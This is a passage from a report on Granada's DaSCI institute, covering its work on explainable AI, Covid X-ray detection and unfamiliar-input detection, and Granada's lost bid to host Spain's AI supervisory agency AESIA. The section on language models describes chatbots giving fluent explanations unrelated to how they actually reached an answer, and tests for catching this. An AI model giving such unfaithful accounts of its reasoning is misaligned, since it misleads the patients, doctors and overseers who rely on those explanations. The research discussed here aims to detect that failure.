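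During training, the team penalised the network whenever an element's contribution contradicted the experts' graph, for example when a pointed arch counted towards a style it did not belong to. The finished system improved on MonuNet, an earlier network for the same photographs, by 3.6%. The team also measured the distance between the credit the network gave each element and the experts' graph. At best, this distance fell from 0.93 to 0.55.

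The gain in accuracy shows that a more readable design need not perform worse. The improvement in the distance is weaker evidence, because the team trained the network to agree with the graph and then measured that agreement. This improvement does not show that visitors or art historians understood the results better. The design also explains only the second step. A person can see that a pointed arch led to the answer "Gothic", but not how the network recognised the arch.

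### Covid on chest X-rays

During the first year of the pandemic, Tabik, Sevillano-García and colleagues worked with the San Cecilio hospital in Granada on detecting Covid from chest X-rays. Some earlier models had reportedly found more than 95% of cases, although radiologists had found only 69% in one study of 64 patients. In *COVIDGR dataset and COVID-SDNet methodology for predicting COVID-19* (2020), the team attributed these high figures to the data. Most of the Covid images in common use showed severe cases and came from many different machines, while the images of healthy people came from other collections. A network could learn to tell the collections apart without learning anything about the disease. Other researchers had found that networks did about as well on images with most of the lungs removed.

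The Granada team built a new collection, COVIDGR, of 852 X-rays from a single machine, half of them from patients with Covid. Each positive case had a positive PCR test, and four radiologists graded its severity by how much of each lung was affected. The team's software cropped each image to the lungs, to remove irrelevant details at the edges. It then made altered versions that exaggerated the features of positive and negative cases, and a neural network used these to classify the image. The share of Covid cases it found depended heavily on severity:

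| Severity on the X-ray | Images | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 79 | 97.7% |
| Moderate | 171 | 86.9% |
| Mild | 100 | 61.8% |
| Normal in appearance, positive PCR | 76 | 28.4% |

Weighted by the number of images, this comes to about 73% of all cases, close to the radiologists' 69% on different patients. For mild cases, the system did only slightly better than chance. Its failure on the last group is less surprising, since the radiologists had seen nothing abnormal there either. Tabik and colleagues suggested that the method could help detect Covid early, but early cases are often mild, and the method was weak on mild cases.

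The study is more valuable for its criticism of other people's data than for its software. It showed that a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between patients, and the team made the collection public so that others could test their models on it. Using one machine removed a source of error but left open how the software would perform in another hospital. Such a tool also became less necessary as rapid antigen tests became widely available.

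### From single systems to a roadmap

Later work at DaSCI addresses the use of software outside the conditions in which it was trained. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) sets out a roadmap for designing systems that can pass an audit. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system should work, including its users, places, data sources and tasks. The idea comes from self-driving cars, which may be safe on a motorway but not in snow. For the Covid software, the conditions would be one type of image from one machine in Granada. The developer then checks that the data are good enough for that purpose before deciding which technical safeguards the system needs.

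Under the roadmap, a system that receives an unfamiliar input should warn the user or decline to answer. STOOD-X, a method listed in DaSCI's *Publications* (2025), is meant to recognise such inputs. Iván Sevillano-García, who had worked on the Covid study, developed it with Julián Luengo and Herrera. The method uses the features a network has learned to measure how far a new image lies from familiar ones, and applies a rank test to check whether the distances are unusually large. Because the test compares only the order of the distances, the method doesn't have to assume that they follow a particular distribution. It then shows the user which visual features led to the warning. STOOD-X performed about as well as the best comparable methods on standard test collections, but these results don't show how well it would work in a hospital.

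Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez, who led the MonuMAI work, now works on finding hidden biases. She and her colleagues developed CUBIC, which looks for concepts that sway an image classifier when they should not, such as grass in the background of a photograph of a cow. DaSCI reports that the method finds biases nobody had listed beforehand and doesn't need examples of the classifier's mistakes.

### Explaining language models

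Language models make the problem harder because they can produce their own explanations. A chatbot that recommends a medical test will readily give a fluent reason, but the reason may have nothing to do with how it arrived at the recommendation. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called TAXAL, which centres on the distinction between *plausible* explanations, which convince a person, and *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer.

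TAXAL has three dimensions. The cognitive dimension concerns whether the user understands the explanation, the functional dimension whether it helps with the task, and the causal dimension whether it is faithful. A designer first identifies who needs the explanation, then decides which dimensions matter most to that person and chooses methods to match. A patient might get a reason in plain language and help taking part in the decision. A doctor would also need to see how the advice would change if the facts were different, and to have a record that would stand up in a later dispute.

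To assess plausibility, researchers can ask people to rate explanations or compare the explanations with human-written ones. Assessing faithfulness requires an intervention. If the chatbot gives a fever as its reason for recommending the test, a researcher can remove the fever from the case and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the explanation is suspect, although the model may have had other sufficient reasons. A faithful explanation can still contain a medical error, so the framework treats truthfulness as a separate quality.

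The framework is a useful guide to what a buyer should ask for, but it mainly combines existing methods, with case studies in law, education, healthcare and public services to show how they might fit together. It doesn't establish that explanations designed this way help patients or doctors make better decisions.

### Two objections

Critics object that post-hoc explanations can make people trust a model they still don't understand. DaSCI's own researchers accept much of this criticism. The MonuMAI team warned that many of the heatmaps used to explain image classifiers rest on loose assumptions, and that users shouldn't trust them blindly. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) goes further, arguing that opening the black box is increasingly difficult with language models, especially for people who are not AI experts, and that researchers should look for explanations outside the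 model, in how people use it.

In a 2025 paper summarised by DaSCI, Herrera replies that the field should judge explanations by how well they suit their audience and how well people and AI work together. This moves towards Ehsan and Riedl's position, but it doesn't remove the risk of misleading explanations, which may also suit their audience very well. TAXAL's requirement for causal tests addresses that risk better.

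*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) instead proposes accepting that some opacity will remain. Developers would first remove avoidable opacity, then set limits on the rest, and finally rely on institutions to supervise the system on the public's behalf. This is realistic, since most patients already trust medicines they can't explain. But they do so because regulators require clinical trials, and supervision of AI will deserve the same trust only if it rests on comparable evidence.

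The other objection is that checklists do not measure safety. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes how the EU's 2020 assessment list turned the seven requirements into checklists. A hospital can truthfully tick a box saying that a doctor oversees the software, even if the doctor is too busy to notice its errors. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025), written partly at DaSCI, has a similar limit. It matches AI's risks to democracy with the requirements and with measures from EU rules, but a match is not evidence that a measure works.

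*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) describes turning the seven requirements into concrete ones for developers as still challenging. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues concede that practical frameworks for trustworthy AI are "not yet a reality". They propose auditing each system against the needs of its particular use and continuing to monitor it afterwards. That would help if the audits included measured results, such as the number of cancers missed in each group of women.

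Herrera (2026) has since argued, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, published in October, that checks on individual AI systems are indispensable but not enough. For example, if a government ran fifty systems on one company's cloud, each might pass its audit while the government became unable to change supplier. He wants regulators to examine such dependencies too, along with who pays for the infrastructure and who profits from it. The argument is conceptual, and he presents its propositions as ideas for others to test.

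### Citations and rankings

DaSCI reported that the explainable-AI survey had more than 7,200 citations by July 2024 and described it as the work of a Granada team led by Herrera. This description overstates Granada's role, because both the first author and the corresponding author were at TECNALIA. Scopus, a database of academic publications, lists 525 citations for the 2023 paper on trustworthy AI by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues.

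For the institute as a whole, Triguero reports more than 600 publications and 15,000 citations for 2022 to 2025. Their field-weighted citation impact is 2.54, about two and a half times the world average for similar publications. These strong figures show that other researchers know the institute's work, but they are not evidence that its methods are correct or in use. Surveys in particular attract citations because they give authors a convenient reference for a definition.

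The draft of the 2030 strategy states that the University of Granada ranks fifth in the world in AI research. No confirmation is available, and Triguero does not mention the ranking among the institute's achievements. The stated goal of making DaSCI a European benchmark is more modest.

Such a ranking depends on what it counts. Rankings by publication count favour large departments, while rankings by citations can depend on a few famous papers. Many also give every university full credit for a joint paper, so Granada would get as much credit for the survey, where it had four of the twelve authors, as for a paper written entirely in the city. Granada could place fifth in one such table, but that would not mean it is the fifth-best place in the world to develop a safe AI system.

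### Use outside the university

DaSCI offers training and consultancy to companies, and its researchers have built several tools for use outside the university. The most developed is IMAIapp, which identifies wood. DaSCI says the app is intended for customs officers, to help them catch illegal trade in protected trees. An officer photographs a sample through a magnifying lens, and within seconds the app names the species, which the officer can compare with the shipping documents. The app won a prize from Spain's AI association in 2024, but DaSCI gives no figures on its actual use.

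Other projects are closer to research. DaSCI's forensic scientists worked with the company Panacea Coop on a method for calculating how strongly a skull matches photographs of a missing person. As of June 2024, they had tested it only on synthetic data. Triguero worked with a lead author who has a Unilever email address on software that estimates how much stock is left in shops' display cabinets. After training on two images per class, it was 91% accurate on new cabinets and 89% when the camera was also new. These are recognition tools, and none is mainly a method for explaining or auditing AI.

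DaSCI's links with the Junta are weaker. It helped with the regional survey of AI capabilities in 2021. In June 2024 the AI Granada Foundation, which shares the institute's building, signed a four-year agreement on AI in healthcare with the foundation that runs Granada's health technology park. The regional ministry for universities supports the park's foundation, which is a public body. It is unclear whether any of the Junta's use cases relies on a DaSCI method.

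## Granada's bid to host Spain's AI supervisory agency

Most claims about Granada's strength in AI come from the city or the Junta. In 2022 the central government compared Granada's claims with those of fifteen other places competing to host AESIA. It rated Granada's bid among the three best but gave the agency to A Coruña, in Galicia.

### The purpose of the agency

Spain's budget law for 2022 authorised the government to create AESIA and provided 5 million euros for its launch (ESMARTCITY, 2022). The EU AI Act, then a proposal, would require every member state to name a supervisor, and the government wanted Spain to be the first to have one.

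*Orden TER/948/2022, de 4 de octubre*, published in the official state gazette (BOE), lists AESIA's planned functions. The agency would run pilots and supervised test spaces, manage a voluntary certification scheme, advise companies and public bodies, and monitor AI's effects on society. It would also carry out inspections and impose fines once the law allowed. The government expected it to start with about forty employees, who would need at least 400 square metres of space.

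The government said it wanted to spread state bodies around the country because they bring jobs to the places that host them and give people far from the capital a better chance to work in them (Ministerio de Política Territorial, *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla*, 2022). The competition to host the AI agency was therefore a tool of regional policy as well as a search for a good place to supervise AI.

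### Procedure and criteria

Royal Decree 209/2022, of 22 March, set the rules for choosing a host. A consultative commission publishes the criteria, and regional and local authorities submit bids. The ministry responsible for the new body assesses the bids, the commission recommends a winner and the cabinet decides. The commission was made up mainly of ministers rather than AI experts, and it included the economy minister, Nadia Calviño, whose ministry also assessed the bids.

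The cabinet opened the procedure on 13 September 2022 and declared it urgent two weeks later. The criteria appeared on 5 October, and candidates had one month to respond. The order gave no weights for the criteria but stressed the importance of a suitable building. The ministry's points appeared only with the final decision, in BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022).

| Criteria | Maximum points |
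|---|---|
| Social and territorial cohesion, public services, unemployment, depopulation (3 each) | 12 |
| Building of at least 400 m² (6) and equipment (3) | 9 |
| Air, rail and road transport (3 each) | 9 |
| University courses, projects and research groups in AI (3 each) | 9 |
| AI business sectors and AI companies nearby (3 each) | 6 |
| Publications, international links, research groups in related fields, research groups in language processing (3 each) | 12 |
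| Number of technology companies, technology companies working on AI, other companies using AI, public initiatives (3 each) | 12 |
| Commitments to hand over the building, pay set-up costs and support relocated staff (3 each) | 9 |
| Suitable premises, support from the regional government, impact analysis (3 each) | 9 |
| **Total** | **87** |

For each item, a bid got 0 points if it did not mention it, 1 if it mentioned it without data, 2 if it met the criterion and 3 if it did so excellently. Four headings covered the building and its equipment, and were worth up to 15 points in total. The ministry gave every bid full marks for public services and road transport because it saw no way to distinguish between the bids in these areas. Bids with a total of at least 69.6 points were classed as "of excellence".

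The sixteen candidates were A Coruña, Alicante, Barcelona, Gijón, Granada, Guadalajara, Jerez de la Frontera, Leganés, Onda, Ourense, Palma, Salamanca, Sant Cugat del Vallès, Segovia, Tenerife and Zaragoza. Onda and Sant Cugat missed the deadline and blamed technical problems. The commission admitted both because it could not rule out a fault in the government's website.

### Granada's case

On 7 June 2022, three months before the procedure opened, the Junta backed Granada as the seat of AESIA and Seville as the seat of the new Spanish Space Agency, in BOJA's *Acuerdo de 7 de junio de 2022, del Consejo de Gobierno* (2022). In July the members of the Pacto por Granada, a forum convened by the city council, also backed Granada's bid. They included the provincial council, the university, the chamber of commerce, two trade unions and the local representatives of both the Junta and the central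 government, according to Universidad de Granada's *Las instituciones del Pacto por Granada respaldan la candidatura* (2022). Universidad de Granada's *Granada suma el apoyo de casi medio centenar de multinacionales y empresas* (2022) reports that about fifty technology companies added their support in September.

The Ayuntamiento de Granada reported that the mayor, Francisco Cuenca, called this unity an unbeatable strength. It also reported that a business leader described Granada as Andalusia's only candidate, although Jerez, in the province of Cádiz, bid too. If a region had more than one candidate, the rules required its government to rank them in its report of support.

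The bid centred on the university. Granada reported more than 185 AI researchers, nine specialised master's degrees and 3,498 AI publications since 1990. It also cited Times Higher Education, which ranked the university fourth in the world for research influence in 2017, and US News, which ranked it 33rd in the world and third in Europe in October 2022. The Junta's agreement in June had put the university fifth, as the draft of the 2030 strategy later did. The ministry's assessment does not name DaSCI, but it lists a laboratory for trustworthy AI with researchers from computing, law and philosophy.

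Francisco Herrera, then head of DaSCI, was also the city's councillor for science. He took part in registering the bid on 4 November (Universidad de Granada, *Inscripción de la candidatura oficial de Granada a la Agencia Española*, 2022). His two roles gave the city expert knowledge of the subject, but they also meant that a leading researcher helped to promote a bid that relied on his own field's achievements.

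The city offered the former hospital of Nuestra Señora de la Salud as the agency's premises and promised to hand it over in time for work to start there in June 2023. It also offered up to 1.3 million euros for building work, equipment, training and help for staff moving to Granada. The bid predicted, less convincingly, that AESIA would raise the province's GDP by 4% and create about 10,000 jobs in five years. That is 250 jobs for each of the agency's first 40 employees, but the ministry repeated the forecast without questioning it.

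### Why the commission chose A Coruña

The ministry rated three bids as excellent: A Coruña, Alicante and Granada. On 5 December the commission voted unanimously for A Coruña, and the cabinet approved the choice the same day. The BOE published the commission's reasons and the ministry's assessments, so readers can compare A Coruña's bid with Granada's.

| | A Coruña | Granada |
|---|---|---|
| Average income per person | €11,453 (Galicia) | €10,463 (province) |
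| Unemployment in the city | 10.9% | 25.7% |
| Building | 1,961 m² | 1,074 m² |
| Commitment to pay set-up costs | None mentioned | Up to €1.3 million |
| Technology companies | 731 | 874 (province) |
| Impact analysis | Some figures, no detailed analysis | Included |

The commission argued that Galicia had fewer state bodies than its population and social weight justified. It added that the region was poorer than the Spanish average, ageing, and losing people from its countryside. An agency in A Coruña could also work with northern Portugal and support language technology in Spain's co-official languages, including Galician.

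The commission praised the size of A Coruña's building and the city's air and rail links. A Coruña also offered staff a welcome office, help with housing costs and up to 2,200 euros per family for dental care. The commission cited the city's AI credentials, including a degree in AI shared by the three Galician universities, 74 AI projects at the Universidade da Coruña since 2012, and 103 local technology companies working with AI. Large firms such as Inditex, the owner of Zara, also used AI.

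The commission scored A Coruña lower than other candidates on unemployment, and acknowledged that its bid had no detailed impact analysis and no commitment on set-up costs. But it raised the ministry's rating of the city's commitments from "very positive" to "excellent", even though the ministry had also noted the missing commitment on set-up costs. It also added the argument about Galicia's lack of state bodies, which is not in the ministry's assessment of A Coruña.

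The commission listed A Coruña's merits without explaining why they outweighed Granada's. Regional balance may be part of the reason. On the same day, Seville won the Space Agency against twenty other candidates, with a fully equipped building and a strong local aerospace industry. The commission's reasons for choosing A Coruña do not mention Seville, but giving Andalusia both new agencies would have fitted poorly with a policy of spreading them around the country. The Junta had backed both bids, and Seville's success may have hurt Granada's chances.

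### Objections and the Supreme Court

The provincial council and the Junta called the decision partisan. The association Juntos por Granada argued that Calviño, who comes from A Coruña, had brought it about, according to The Objective's *El TS admite el recurso de una asociación de Granada*. Her seat on the commission made the suspicion understandable, but it is not evidence that she influenced the vote, and her own ministry had put Granada in the top group.

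The ministry's assessment is better evidence that Granada may have scored higher than A Coruña, although the published decision contains no totals to confirm this. The ministry lists the best bids in the order Granada, Alicante, A Coruña, which could be a ranking but is also reverse alphabetical order. It gave Granada the top grade on every criterion it graded in words except equipment. A Coruña fell short of the top grade on several criteria, including its commitments and its number of technology companies.

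The government answered that A Coruña had passed an objective, technical assessment and won the commission's unanimous vote. It also cited its commitment to decentralise the public sector. The first argument would be stronger if the government had published the scores. The decentralisation argument is harder to dispute, since territorial cohesion was among the criteria from the start.

Granada's city council and university each appealed to the Supreme Court (BOE, *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023*, 2023). The council still had a Socialist mayor, from the same party as Spain's prime minister, so the dispute was not only between rival parties. The political group Teruel Existe also sued over Seville's victory (BOE, 2023).

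The court refused to suspend the decision because it saw no risk of an irreversible situation, and it found that the association had no standing. About a year after A Coruña was chosen, it ruled against Granada on the ground that the final, reasoned decision belonged to the cabinet, without deciding which city had the better bid. Granada's new mayor called the judgment unjust (Ahora Granada, *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*).

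### AESIA in A Coruña, and Granada's alternative

A Coruña's city council agreed to hand over a building called La Terraza in June 2024 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024). AESIA's first employees worked from home. In February 2025 they moved into temporary offices in the Casa de Veeduría while builders refurbished La Terraza (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *La AESIA comienza su actividad presencial en la ciudad de A Coruña*, 2025). The agency's governing council then had six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the director general, CASADOMO reported.

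Since August 2025, AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to 35 million euros, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). By September 2026 it was based in La Terraza, where it received officials from Poland and Lithuania for advice on applying the EU AI Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). Its current staff size is unclear.

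The host university has benefited from having the agency nearby. Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026) describes plans for joint work on AI literacy and specialist training, and some of the university's researchers belong to AESIA's advisory ideas laboratory. AESIA's director, Alberto Gago, said the university's support helped bring the agency to the city. Granada's researchers can still work with AESIA, but without the advantage of being nearby.

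The Junta instead plans to base its own AI centre in Granada. The centre's pilots and standards would overlap with some of AESIA's original functions, but it would not replace a national supervisor and would have to deal with AESIA.

### The result as evidence of research strength

Granada's place in the top group is useful evidence because the ministry that made the assessment had no obvious reason to favour the city. But the ministry worked largely from material the candidates submitted. University teaching, research and international links accounted for at most 21 of the 87 points, or 24%. A city could make up for weaker research with a better building, better transport or a stronger case for regional aid.

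The scale also hid differences between strong candidates. For publications, Granada reported 3,498 AI papers over 32 years, and the University of Alicante reported 378 over ten. The assessment of A Coruña cited the output of all Galician universities in every subject, with no count of AI papers. All three received a grade of excellent. Because each item was worth at most three points, Granada could gain little from its research record even if it was far ahead.

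Barcelona's result is another reason not to treat the competition as a ranking of AI research or industry. Alicante reached the top group and Barcelona did not, although the province of Barcelona had 23.7% of Spain's AI companies in 2018 and the province of Alicante had 2.8%, according to figures in Alicante's bid.
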